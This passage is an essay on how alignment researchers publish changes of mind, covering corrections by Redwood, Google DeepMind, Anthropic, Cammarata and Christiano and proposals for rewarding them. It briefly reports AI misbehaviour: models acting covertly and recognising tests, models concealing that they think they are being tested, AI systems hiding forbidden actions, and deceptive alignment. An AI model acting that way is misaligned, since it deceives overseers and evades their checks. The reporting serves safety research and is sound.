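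The insecure-code experiment by Betley and colleagues first circulated as a preprint, and *Nature* published it in January 2026. If they found a serious error, they could formally correct or retract the paper, as psychologists can. Models' measured abilities are also improving faster than forecasters expect. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model that had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. These figures measure ability, but as more capable systems appear, alignment researchers can test more of their claims about what such systems will do.

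Psychology's norm applies with little change to claims about present models, but experiments still leave the larger predictions open. Schoen and colleagues found that models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, and that this recognition made covert actions less common. The 0.4% rate may therefore understate how often the models would act covertly outside tests. A psychologist would have the same worry if participants had guessed the purpose of a study.

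Results from current models are also evidence about future ones only if the two are alike. Daniel Filan, interviewed in *Big Picture AI Safety*, recalled that many people once expected the first generally intelligent system to look like AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. He suspected people were making the same mistake about language models. A researcher who shares this suspicion could accept the results of every experiment on current models without changing their beliefs about future ones.

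## Changes of mind that alignment researchers have published

Even without decisive tests, some alignment researchers have said publicly that they no longer hold a view they once published. Some had made a mistake, others had seen new evidence, and others had changed their goals without giving up any particular claim. The cases below show where researchers put these statements, whether readers of the original work are likely to find them, and how colleagues responded. The cases are a varied selection, so they can't show how common such statements are.

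### A result described too favourably

In May 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, reported an attempt to make a language model extremely reliable. The model had to continue a three-sentence story with text in which no one was injured. Injuries stood in for the catastrophes future systems might cause. The researchers trained a classifier to reject any continuation that contained an injury. They then tried adversarial training, in which people search for examples that fool the classifier and the researchers retrain it on those examples.

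A very strict version of the classifier let through injuries only about 0.003% of the time even before adversarial training, and an estimated 0.002% afterwards, with a large margin of error on the second figure. After the training, contractors with special rewriting tools needed 26 minutes to find an example that fooled the classifier, up from 13. The researchers described this as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the risk of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later.

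In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pointed out that the training had only doubled the effort needed to find a failure, when he had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude. One of the researchers replied that he had hoped for more too, and wished the post had discussed this. Another reader questioned the claim that the tools cut the effort of finding failures by a factor of about 1,000, because the researchers had compared using the tools with checking random text. When the team compared contractors with and without the tools, those with them were only twice as fast.

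That September, Daniel Ziegler (2022) wrote on the team's behalf in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the tone of the first post had been too positive and that they regretted "giving a misleading impression". A colleague had since taken about 40 minutes to build a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of containing an injury. Ziegler also suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier learning to spot telltale signs of the contractors' examples, which would not make it better at recognising injuries generally.

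Redwood's mistake was mainly in what it had led readers to conclude from its measurements, which it did not withdraw. A journal's correction notice usually fixes an error of fact, so it would have suited this case poorly. Redwood instead put a notice at the top of the original post with a link to the new one, and marked a later passage whose claims it no longer completely stood by. Anyone who opens the original sees the correction first, whereas Julia Strand had to ask her publisher to make the notice on her article more prominent.

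Readers responded well. Ziegler's post has a vote score of 143, and the original has 142. In a later review of LessWrong's 2022 posts, Habryka praised the team for not insisting on a positive framing, and said the post had made him hopeful that people who overstate things could say "oops", learn and move on. Another commenter thought the team was now being unfair to its own work. The site's users take pride in changing their minds, though, so most authors can expect a less friendly audience.

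### A method that disappointed

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which people can't read directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few components from a large set. Researchers hoped each component would correspond to a concept a person could recognise. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal notes by the company's interpretability team, lists components that respond to Hebrew and to email spam.

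*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) described sparse autoencoders as effective at discovering interpretable features. The researchers worked at Google DeepMind, whose interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to study the basic science behind them.

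Nobody had a list of a model's true concepts to check the components against. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, reported a more practical test. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were going to help with ambitious safety problems later, they should already help with something simpler. They chose the task of detecting harmful user requests, even when disguised with a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards.

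For comparison, the team used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that give a weight to every number in the activations. The team expected a probe based on a few meaningful components to handle unfamiliar jailbreaks better, because it would have less opportunity to learn irrelevant patterns from the training examples.

| Detector | On familiar kinds of prompt | On unfamiliar prompts and jailbreaks |
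|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| Probe on about 20 components | Worked well | Distinctly worse |
| Probe on a single component | Could not fit even the training examples | Much worse |

Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the test was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. They had used the autoencoders' components to find and remove accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. Without that cleanup, the ordinary probes might have learned the wrong patterns.

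The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It still considered them useful for some purposes, such as finding faults in a dataset, but no longer expected them to transform the field, and speculated that researchers had invested too much in them. Smith and colleagues say that their own result alone would not have made them change direction, but other groups had also found negative results on related tasks, and there were few convincing successes.

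Evidence that builds up gradually might never prompt a lone theorist to announce a change of mind. A research team has to decide every so often what to work on next, and that gives it a reason to review the evidence as a whole. It also has a practical reason to explain its decision, since other groups may be about to spend money on the same method.

Nothing in Smith and colleagues' account shows that the team's earlier papers contained an error. Pursuing a promising method can be reasonable even if it later fails. However, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, who worked with Neel Nanda, the leader of the Google DeepMind team, did revise a result of their own. They had posted early findings on using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in probes, and in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* they reported that their results were now "substantially more negative". They wrote that they had "really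 wanted SAEs to win" and that promising results had misled them several times, but the advantage disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong simpler method to compare with.

The full study by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), appeared at a leading machine learning conference. It found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders even at spotting accidental patterns and poor data, one of the uses that Smith and colleagues had counted in the autoencoders' favour. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites the negative results as a reason for concern and tests whether the autoencoders do better than random baselines.

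Smith and colleagues published their results as a forum post because they did not think the material suited a paper. The forum has no minimum standard of completeness, so it gives researchers the kind of venue that some respondents to the Loss-of-Confidence survey lacked. LessWrong also links the team's updates in a sequence, so readers of the March 2025 post can continue to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which announced a broader shift from ambitious reverse-engineering towards immediate safety problems. The 2024 conference paper is not in that sequence.

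Anthropic's interpretability team has used an even simpler way to mark a change of mind. In January 2024 the team recommended "ghost grads", a technique for reviving parts of a sparse autoencoder that had stopped responding to anything, and said the technique worked significantly better than the previous method. In a later update, the team reported a bug that had made the program treat every part as unresponsive at the start of training. Both notes now begin with a statement that the team's views on ghost grads have changed and a pointer to its March 2024 update.

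The one-line notice is hard to miss, but readers have to follow its pointer to learn the reason. Anthropic had asked readers to treat the January notes like preliminary results a colleague mentions at a lab meeting. Researchers who publish a claim this tentatively have less to take back, which fits Kreps and Kriner's finding that reversals can reduce trust in scientists who have played down their uncertainty.

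### An aim given up

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a larger change. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had mainly aimed to understand fully how neural networks work, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared this goal to a highly accurate MRI scan of a model. He wrote that it had often felt distant, but that several breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track.

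The team now focuses on research that it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but most of his reasons for the change concern problems that have become urgent. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the written reasoning may miss more. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

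One product of the new direction is a tool that translates a model's activations into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used it to check a Claude model before release and found cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Kantamneni also reported the negative results on sparse autoencoders, and a co-author, Ziegler, wrote Redwood's correction. Publishing disappointing results evidently did not stop either of them from finding work at a leading AI company, although two cases are too few to show whether it helped or hurt.

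A team that gives up an aim isn't necessarily admitting an error. It may think full understanding is still possible and worth having but that other work has become more valuable, or it may have concluded that the aim was unrealistic from the start. Lindsey's explanation combines some disappointment with new needs, so a reader can't tell how much each contributed to the change. The difference matters to a student deciding whether to take up the old programme, because new needs at Anthropic would be a much weaker reason to avoid it than evidence that it can't succeed.

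Lindsey also says the priorities had shifted over the previous year. Outsiders who relied on the team's earlier statements may have had an outdated picture for months. The team could not have attached a notice to a single original because it had described the old aim in many papers and posts. The update does state that aim in its opening sentence, so readers can see what changed.

### A finding its author reinterpreted

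In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, withdrew his interpretation of a well-known result. *Zoom In*, a 2020 article he wrote with five others, examined how the network InceptionV1 recognises images. Some of InceptionV1's neurons, the small units that make up a network, seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars.

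The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts together in a way that lets it separate them later. *Zoom In* illustrated this with a car detector that appeared to spread its signal across a set of dog neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata writes that he and his colleague Chris Olah thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination. It was the only circuit of this kind shown in *Zoom In*, and the only one he ever saw.

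Cammarata blames the misreading partly on weak tools and on flaws in InceptionV1's design. When he corrected the design but kept the network's size and training data the same, he found that at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He and his colleagues had previously found almost none that were. He reports a similar reversal for language models. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. From preliminary checks of a more recent model, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function when each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately.

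Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate concepts that a network has combined. If he is right that networks rarely combine them, researchers may have spent years on an unnecessary step. The disappointing results at Google DeepMind fit this explanation but don't establish it, because the autoencoders could have failed for many other reasons.

Cammarata found the problem himself by reexamining the old evidence, and he says plainly that the classic examples were errors. His essay cites the article it corrects, but that helps only people who start with the essay. He speaks only for himself, as Carney did, and his co-authors may disagree.

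According to Newsroom America's October 2026 report on the essay's reception, one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history, but Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said it gave the public an unrealistic picture of a field whose researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

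Both the praise and the criticism were mainly about Cammarata's new claim. He replaced a discouraging conclusion with a hopeful one, whereas Carney withdrew an exciting finding without a replacement. His experience is therefore weak evidence that colleagues reward people for admitting mistakes. It also shows why readers shouldn't treat an author's withdrawal as final. Cammarata calls his new view a working hypothesis, and if it is wrong, the interpretation he abandoned may have been closer to the truth.

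### An expectation about future systems

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote extensively about alignment between 2014 and 2020. In a 2023 online discussion about whether alignment researchers had admitted their wrong predictions, he summarised his old views and invited readers to find passages that contradicted the summary. He thought most of the views had held up fairly well, but wrote "I was wrong" about one important point.

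The point concerned reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for what it does. In 2018 and 2019 Christiano mainly expected powerful AI to resemble AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games by playing against itself. He thought developers would use most of their computing power to reward systems for succeeding at long tasks, and he worried that this would make the systems both more capable and harder to align. The language models of 2023 had instead acquired most of their abilities by learning to predict text, with a little reinforcement learning at the end.

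This may not have been a mistake in the sense that Strand's bug was. For the discussion, Christiano looked up forecasts he had made in autumn 2018. He had given a 15% chance that by 2028 training on short tasks would be enough to produce AI capable of transforming society. In half of those cases, he expected engineering problems to delay the transformation itself. An outcome with a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven, so even if this one does happen, it will be only modest evidence against his reasoning. Christiano thought the forecasts looked reasonable.

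Readers of his public essays could not have known these numbers. He also said that by 2017 he had expected reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, to work well for language models. He had discussed this inside OpenAI but not made it clear in public. Part of what looked like a change of mind was therefore views he already held but had not published, and publishing a dated forecast would have made them known.

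About a year later, another participant asked whether Christiano had been less wrong than he thought. AI companies had begun to release "reasoning" models, which are trained with much more reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Strand's error will always be an error, but new developments can make an abandoned prediction look more plausible again. Authors who withdraw a prediction would help readers by saying what evidence would lead them to reinstate it.

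The person who had criticised alignment researchers conceded in reply that he had generalised too broadly about them and that Christiano's record looked better than most. But Christiano made his admission in a comment in a long discussion, where people reading his earlier essays could easily miss it. The psychologists who had mentioned their doubts only in a talk or a blog post had the same problem.

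His openness has also given critics more material. Richard Ngo, another former OpenAI researcher, examines Christiano's influence at length in *What just happened?* (2026), a history of how alignment researchers helped to speed up AI. Ngo thinks events have vindicated Christiano's argument that AI would advance more gradually than some colleagues predicted, but criticises him for joining OpenAI and never challenging it publicly while he worked there. Ngo also thanks Christiano for recording his thinking in enough detail to trace, and notes that other people influenced events in ways that are harder to document.

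### A plan that seems to have lapsed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is one of the oldest organisations in alignment research. In 2026, the researcher Wei Dai wrote in the comments on an earlier part of Ngo's history that MIRI had planned for years to build a self-improving, friendly AI itself, with a small team. Ngo asked for evidence that this was still the plan in 2016.

Dai cited MIRI's statements from around 2013 and a later conversation with someone who had worked there. He said he could not remember or find a clear retraction until much later. He also said that by 2016 MIRI was moving, or had largely moved, towards a more limited kind of AI that would carry out one crucial task. Another participant doubted that MIRI still had the original plan by then, because its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had said in an interview that he did his "crying in 2015", apparently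 meaning that he had lost hope.

Ngo suspected that Dai was overstating the case, and noted that other readers' votes suggested the same. But in his next instalment he wrote that, as he understood it, MIRI had tried to build such an AI itself, and he referred readers to Dai's comment.

A retraction may exist even though one person couldn't find it, and the original plan may have been sensible when MIRI made it. But well-informed people were relying on memory, an old conversation and a remark in an interview to work out what a leading organisation had believed ten years earlier. A dated paragraph from MIRI would have settled much of this. It would also have helped donors and potential recruits at the time, who had to decide whether to support a plan that MIRI might already have been abandoning.

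Ngo also admits in his history that he once strongly downvoted a post by another researcher, Adam Shimi, about the alignment community's reluctance to criticise AI companies. He discovered the vote when he looked at the post again while writing the history. He thinks he was afraid that such criticism would alienate OpenAI, and he was horrified at how "sycophantic" he had been. Votes on the forum are anonymous, so nobody else was likely to find out. He made the admission unprompted, but it concerned his conduct rather than a published claim.

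### Which cases psychology's rules would accept

The Loss-of-Confidence Project accepted only authors who had lost confidence in the main result of an empirical study and blamed their own theory or methods. Few of these cases would clearly qualify for a similar project in alignment research that kept that rule and counted forum posts as publications.

| Case | Would it qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
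| Redwood's injury classifier | Probably | The team blamed its own methods and presentation, but kept its measurements |
| Kantamneni and Engels's early results | Probably | Weak comparisons had made the method look better than it was |
| Anthropic's ghost grads | Possibly | A bug would count if it was the main reason for the change |
| Cammarata's car circuit | Probably | He misread the evidence, but the circuit was one example in a longer article |
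| Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders | No | New evidence lowered the team's hopes for the method without overturning an earlier result |
| Anthropic's aim of full understanding | No | An aim is not an empirical finding |
| Christiano's expectation | No | It was a prediction, not the result of a study |
| MIRI's plan | No | It was a plan, and its authors' reasons for leaving it are unclear |

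Cammarata's case resembles the psychologists' statements that reported invalid inferences. Redwood's is harder to classify because it depends on which result counts as the main one. The team still believed its measurement that adversarial training doubled the time needed to find a failure, but it had lost much of its confidence that the training had made the classifier more robust in general. Most readers would have cared about the broader claim, so the psychology project's organisers would probably have accepted a statement about it.

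All four cases that might qualify concern experiments on existing models. The rules exclude claims about a method's promise and predictions about future systems, the two kinds of claim that are hardest to test decisively. Christiano said "I was wrong" more directly than almost anyone else here, but the rules exclude him because he had no study to lose confidence in.

The psychologists designed the rules to find the admissions that carried the most stigma, so this is not a flaw in them. Authors who have only changed their plans or learned from new evidence have nothing to confess, so they should find it easier to speak up, but they may also feel less need to. Redwood knew that its post was misleading people and had a clear reason to correct it, while an organisation that gradually adopts a better plan may never notice that its readers still believe in the old one.

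## Incentives for publishing changes of mind in alignment

The scientists in the Loss-of-Confidence survey kept quiet about their doubts for reasons that alignment researchers could share. Some of those reasons should matter less in alignment research, where people can amend their own forum posts in minutes. Others may matter more, because many alignment researchers work for AI companies or depend on a few donors.

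### Uncertain doubts and small errors

The survey's respondents most often said that they weren't sure enough of their doubts. An alignment researcher can stay unsure for years, since the evidence usually arrives in small pieces, and without a threshold they can always think it falls just short of enough. Deciding in advance how much evidence is enough would help, but authors rarely do this in print. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2026) used an AI model to classify 191 position papers, which argue for a view, from two leading machine learning conferences. Only one paper named an observation that would undermine its position, although the model classified all 191, by a permissive standard, as implying a testable claim. The papers cover machine learning in general, so alignment authors may differ.

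The next most common reason was that the finding had attracted little attention. Forum authors can see their votes and comments, but these don't show whether somebody relies on a detail. OpenAI's influential 2020 alignment paper *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* considered having one model write n answers and a second model pick the best. It gave the formula log n − (n − 1)/n for how far this moves the answers from the first model's usual ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues point out in *Position* that the formula is only a loose upper limit. If a model always writes the same answer, picking the best of 16 changes nothing, yet the formula gives about 1.8 instead of 0. Other researchers used the formula to study how models exploit flaws in their reward, and a one-sentence correction might have saved them some trouble. Schaeffer and colleagues know of nobody who has rechecked the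 original results.

### Colleagues and co-authors

A third of the silent respondents worried about hurting their co-authors' feelings. Alignment researchers may have the same worry about most of the people in their social lives. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, almost every safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or partners in the same office or at a leading AI company. Someone who publicly gives up on a line of research may be implying that a friend's job is pointless.

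In *Exercise*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum about things people had got wrong, one person described coming to think that alignment was too hard to be the right priority. (Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that funds much of AI safety.) The view was "socially inconvenient" because many of the writer's friends were excited about alignment, and it became easier to acknowledge once hopelessness was fashionable. If other people behave like this, they will announce their changes of mind after opinion has shifted, when colleagues learn the least from them.

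Co-authors can also disagree about whether there is anything to correct. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a 2014 paper, cited nearly 14,000 times, on representing documents as lists of numbers. Its second author has said publicly that nobody could reproduce his co-author's results, but readers can learn this only by piecing together scattered online comments.

A quarter of the respondents who stayed silent mentioned the lack of a venue for publishing a change of mind. In alignment, this is mainly a problem for researchers who publish at conferences. Schaeffer and colleagues write that the largest machine learning conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper and no way for authors to attach a correction. Authors may withdraw an accepted paper, but hardly anyone does, even after acknowledging a mistake. Researchers who post their work on a forum can add a notice the same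 day they find a mistake.

### Employers and funders

Company researchers may need permission before they can publish a change of mind. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts for unflattering implications, and that most feedback from outside the research team concerned appearances rather than rigour. The employee said this influenced which projects people were willing to start, since they might not get permission to publish. A former researcher at the company also said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

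This testimony is anonymous and concerns one company. Jacob Hilton, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, though he suspected that such insulation had become harder to maintain. Google DeepMind's researchers were able to publish their disappointment with sparse autoencoders, and Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had given up one of its aims. But a company has little to lose by admitting that a research method didn't work, and more to lose if an employee becomes convinced that its products are dangerous or its safety plan won't work.

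If AI companies approve reassuring statements more readily than alarming ones, the changes of mind that reach the public will be a biased sample. Suppose that 20 company researchers change their view of how dangerous AI is, with ten becoming more worried and ten less. If company reviewers approve nine of the reassuring statements and three of the alarming ones, the field will seem to readers to be growing less worried. A researcher could avoid the review by resigning first, but few people will give up a job to correct an old forecast.

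Independent researchers may feel the opposite pressure. Transformer reports that federal agencies have little interest in funding alignment research, so most organisations in the field turn to donors who worry about advanced AI. The largest such donor it names is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. A researcher who decides that the risk is small, or that a donor's favourite approach is useless, may fear losing the next grant.

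Funding is concentrated, but Transformer doesn't report anyone losing a grant for changing their mind. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder and evidently tolerates an article about the drawbacks of its influence. Still, researchers can censor themselves without being threatened, and they have few other funders to turn to when one donor pays for so much of the field.

Junior researchers have the most reason to be careful about publicly withdrawing a claim. Applications to MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers, grew about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer compares its admission rate to Harvard's. An applicant with one or two publications would lose much of their record by withdrawing one. Yang and colleagues suggest that junior researchers also take a greater risk when they propose a new research direction, because hiring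 committees may dismiss it as speculation. They offer this as a possible explanation for their findings, but didn't measure it. If they are right, junior researchers would risk their reputations both by making a bold claim and by withdrawing it.

### An open call with different rules

The Loss-of-Confidence Project offered psychologists a publication in return for statements that they had lost confidence in their own findings. It also planned to release the statements together, which was meant to reduce the stigma, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Even so, it collected only 13 statements. A version for alignment research would need different entry rules, since the original ones exclude forecasts, arguments and plans. The right-hand column below lists suggested rules.

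| Rule in psychology | Possible rule for alignment research |
|---|---|
| The study reported a new empirical finding | The author published a specific claim, which may be a finding, argument, forecast or plan |
| The author has lost confidence in the main result | The author's odds on the claim have at least doubled or halved since they last stated them |
| The cause was mainly a flaw in the theory or methods | The author says whether the cause was an error, new evidence or new priorities |
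| The author takes responsibility for the flaw | The author speaks only for himself or herself and says what would reverse the change |

The second rule deals with gradual loss of confidence. The researcher whose confidence slipped from 80% to 44% in four small steps would publish updates at 64% and 44%, because no single step halves the odds but two together do. The rule also covers changes for unlikely events that look small in percentage points, such as a move from 5% to 10%, which more than doubles the odds. Authors who never gave a number could instead ask whether they would still publish the claim as they wrote it.

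Rewarding revisions might encourage people to make needless ones. Someone who wants to seem open-minded could move from 50% to 70% and back every few months. Readers can detect this in a long enough record, because probability theory limits how much a careful forecaster moves on average. Anyone who expects to be more confident next month should be more confident already, so justified changes have no predictable direction. It follows that if a forecaster starts at probability p, the squares of all later changes add up to no more than p(1 − p) on average. For a forecaster who starts at 50%, this limit is 0.25. Each change of 20 percentage points adds 0.04, so they should average no more than about six such changes per question, however long the question stays open. A forecaster can exceed the limit on one question by chance, but one whose average exceeds it across dozens of questions is overreacting.

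Authors may also fear that opponents will quote their admissions. People who think the danger from AI is exaggerated would welcome a list of alignment researchers' mistakes. Rohrer and colleagues describe a similar worry in psychology, where readers may take a correction to one part of a study as a reason to dismiss all of it. Authors can make misleading quotation harder by saying in the same paragraph what they still believe. Some of this quotation would be fair, though, because outsiders should trust a field's next confident argument less if many of its earlier ones have failed.

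The organisers could also invite replies from everyone who wrote an influential post five years earlier, and publish the answer "I still believe this" alongside the rest. Replying would then no longer imply admitting a mistake, and opponents would have to quote all the replies or be seen to quote selectively. Readers would also learn from authors who stand by their claims. LessWrong's users already review old posts, and Redwood Research received late praise for its correction that way, so the organisers could use that review to ask authors whether they still believe what they wrote.

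### A thread with ground rules

The Effective Altruism Forum thread was a much more casual open call for people to find something they had once claimed, explain why they no longer believed it, and reflect on how to avoid similar mistakes. Under its rules, participants had to be supportive and take any argument about the original claim back to where the claim first appeared. The second rule is useful because it lets people describe a mistake without having to defend themselves on the spot.

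Only a few people described their own mistakes. One had believed until about 2020 that specialised AI services would be cheaper and more useful than general AI. Another had expected AI to go straight from less capable than any human to superintelligent, having often heard this and never questioned it. Others had misjudged Russia's intentions towards Ukraine or praised a post too warmly. Hardly any of these admissions corrected published research, and the only reward for them was a friendly reply.

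Participants explained why it is hard to contribute to such threads. One said it was difficult to notice a change of mind or to remember exactly what they had believed before. Another had made no forecast and so could describe the mistake only vaguely. Recording beliefs with a date and a probability would reduce both problems. When asked which other beliefs might depend on social rewards, the person who had found doubt socially inconvenient said there were some, but that a public forum was not a comfortable place to discuss them. Ground rules that encourage kindness can't fully protect people whose friends and future employers read the site.

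### Notices on the original

Adding a notice to the original work earns an author almost no credit, but it takes little time and reaches the readers who need it. In April 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a report that put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note beside that figure saying his estimate had risen above 10%. Anyone who looks up the number in the report sees both, and Carlsmith didn't have to write a new paper or call the old figure a mistake.

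Forums make it easy to change a post without telling anyone. Someone who quoted the earlier version may then seem to have invented the quotation, and the author may seem to have been right all along. An author who posts a notice about a change of mind should therefore date it and leave the old wording visible. Conference organisers would first have to let authors attach such notices to papers. Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to link criticism to the paper it concerns, much as journals link corrections.

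Rohrer and colleagues cite evidence that many medical journals published correction letters only after a long delay, if at all. Alignment researchers who post on forums already have a better system for corrections than journals do, and mostly need to get into the habit of using it.

### Conference tracks for criticism

In a NeurIPS 2025 position paper, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a "Refutations and Critiques" track that would also accept researchers' criticism of their own work. Researchers would be rewarded with a publication as prestigious as any other at the conference. Such work currently earns little credit. One researcher discovered that the developers of a new training method had compared it with a badly tuned rival, but he reported this only on Twitter because he thought the field wouldn't value a paper about it.

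Reviewers would judge each critique partly by how influential the original work was and how much the critique changed people's understanding of it. This would prevent people from getting credit by confessing to trivial errors. It would also exclude small but useful corrections, which are better handled by a notice. The original authors could respond, which should discourage personal attacks.

Critics make mistakes too. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a refutation of a method for protecting image classifiers against attack. The critics who wrote it later found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. An author who withdraws a paper too hastily under criticism could do similar harm, so self-criticism also needs review.

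*A Case for a "Refutations and Critiques" Track in Statistics Journals* (Li, 2025) describes critical errors in the proofs of two published statistics papers and calls for a similar platform in that field. NeurIPS has not adopted the track as proposed, but in 2026 it made two changes in the same direction.

NeurIPS (2026) let authors label a submission "Negative Results", with a high bar for originality and significance. The two papers it gives as examples are a proof that several definitions of fairness can't all hold at once and a demonstration that the usual explanations of why neural networks work on new data were inadequate. Both overturned other people's beliefs. The label is for surprising findings that something fails, so an author who merely withdraws an old claim probably wouldn't qualify. The label might suit work like Google DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders,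 which the team had thought unsuitable for a paper.

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018 as an invitation to repeat published experiments, has become an official part of the NeurIPS conference. *MLRC 2026* explains that such studies do badly when judged on novelty, the field's usual standard, so the organisers have increased the rewards. They moved publication to a more prestigious journal in 2023, held their own conference in 2025, and can now offer a place at NeurIPS. They promise to value careful studies that fail to reproduce a result as highly as those that succeed.

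NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the arrangement as an experiment. The journal must accept a study first, and the study doesn't appear in the conference's proceedings. The study must also concern work published since 2025 in a leading machine learning conference or journal, which excludes forum posts and most of the older papers whose authors are likely to have had second thoughts. The first studies will be presented in Sydney between 6 and 13 December 2026, so the effect on researchers' behaviour is still unknown.

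### Paying people to find errors

Software companies pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who find flaws in their programs. The University of Bern's ERROR project applies this idea to published research, starting with psychology. It pays investigators a basic fee to examine an important paper, plus a bonus that grows with the severity of what they find. The authors must agree to the examination and promise to take appropriate action. They are also paid, but only if their work proves reliable. The project has 250,000 Swiss francs to spend between February 2024 and January 2028, and one of its aims is to find out whether the benefits justify the cost.

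The ERROR project rewards authors for being right rather than for admitting that they were wrong, so an author who already knows of a serious error has good reason not to take part. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, reported early in the project that two selected papers' authors had declined to take part, and that some researchers worried about their reputations. Authors may decline only because they are busy, but if confident authors agree more often, the project will underestimate how common errors are in the literature. It could reduce this bias by also paying authors who disclose a serious problem before the investigator starts work.

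The scientists Russell Poldrack and Jan Wessel argue in The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* that their field should remove the stigma from mistakes. Both took part in the trial, Wessel by submitting his work and Poldrack by checking it, so they were probably open to this view from the start.

An author can also set up a bounty alone. In *Bug Bounty Program*, the psychologist Arslan offers a beer for a typo and €10 for a coding error that changes a number in a supplement. He promises to post a note about every bug and to start a correction or retraction for the more serious ones, although he can't say how long these will take because he has co-authors. The sums are small, but a careless researcher who made the same promise would risk having to publish many corrections. The different rewards also distinguish typos from more serious errors.

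ERROR's investigators need full access to a study's data and code. In an alignment version, investigators could get this access for work on openly available models, but often not for work inside companies, whose best models outsiders can't examine. The papers that face the strictest publication review would therefore also be the hardest to check.

AI is making the search for ordinary errors much cheaper. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how well AI models detect errors in papers that evaluate public policies. About 18 months before the September 2026 report, the first reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July one model found 99% in a test with a single error per paper. The lowest price of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

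If models do as well on machine learning papers, authors who stay silent about an error will be more likely to be caught, which strengthens the selfish case for admitting it first. Authors can also run the check on their own old papers, which would help those who suspect a problem but never find time to redo the analysis. The check wouldn't reveal an experiment that an author ran and left out, or settle whether a forecast about future AI is wrong.

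When checking takes little effort, it is also easier to get credit for admitting trivial errors, since a researcher could list 50 harmless ones in an afternoon. Colleagues would do better to ask how much depended on the mistaken claim than to count admissions. The Ctrl-Z Award takes this approach by requiring a substantial error.

### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

Two philanthropic funders have offered money to anyone who could change the funders' views about AI. In September 2022 the Future Fund, financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million. It published its own probabilities, including a 15% chance of catastrophe from loss of control if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. The largest prizes were for arguments that changed these probabilities the most. FTX collapsed that November, before the deadline for entries,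 and the fund's staff resigned.

Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023 and divided $225,000 among six essays. Several argued that the danger was smaller or further away than many alignment researchers believed. One argued that financial markets were not behaving as if transformative AI was close. This offers some reassurance to researchers who fear that the field's largest funder won't tolerate such views, but a one-off prize doesn't provide the yearly salary they need.

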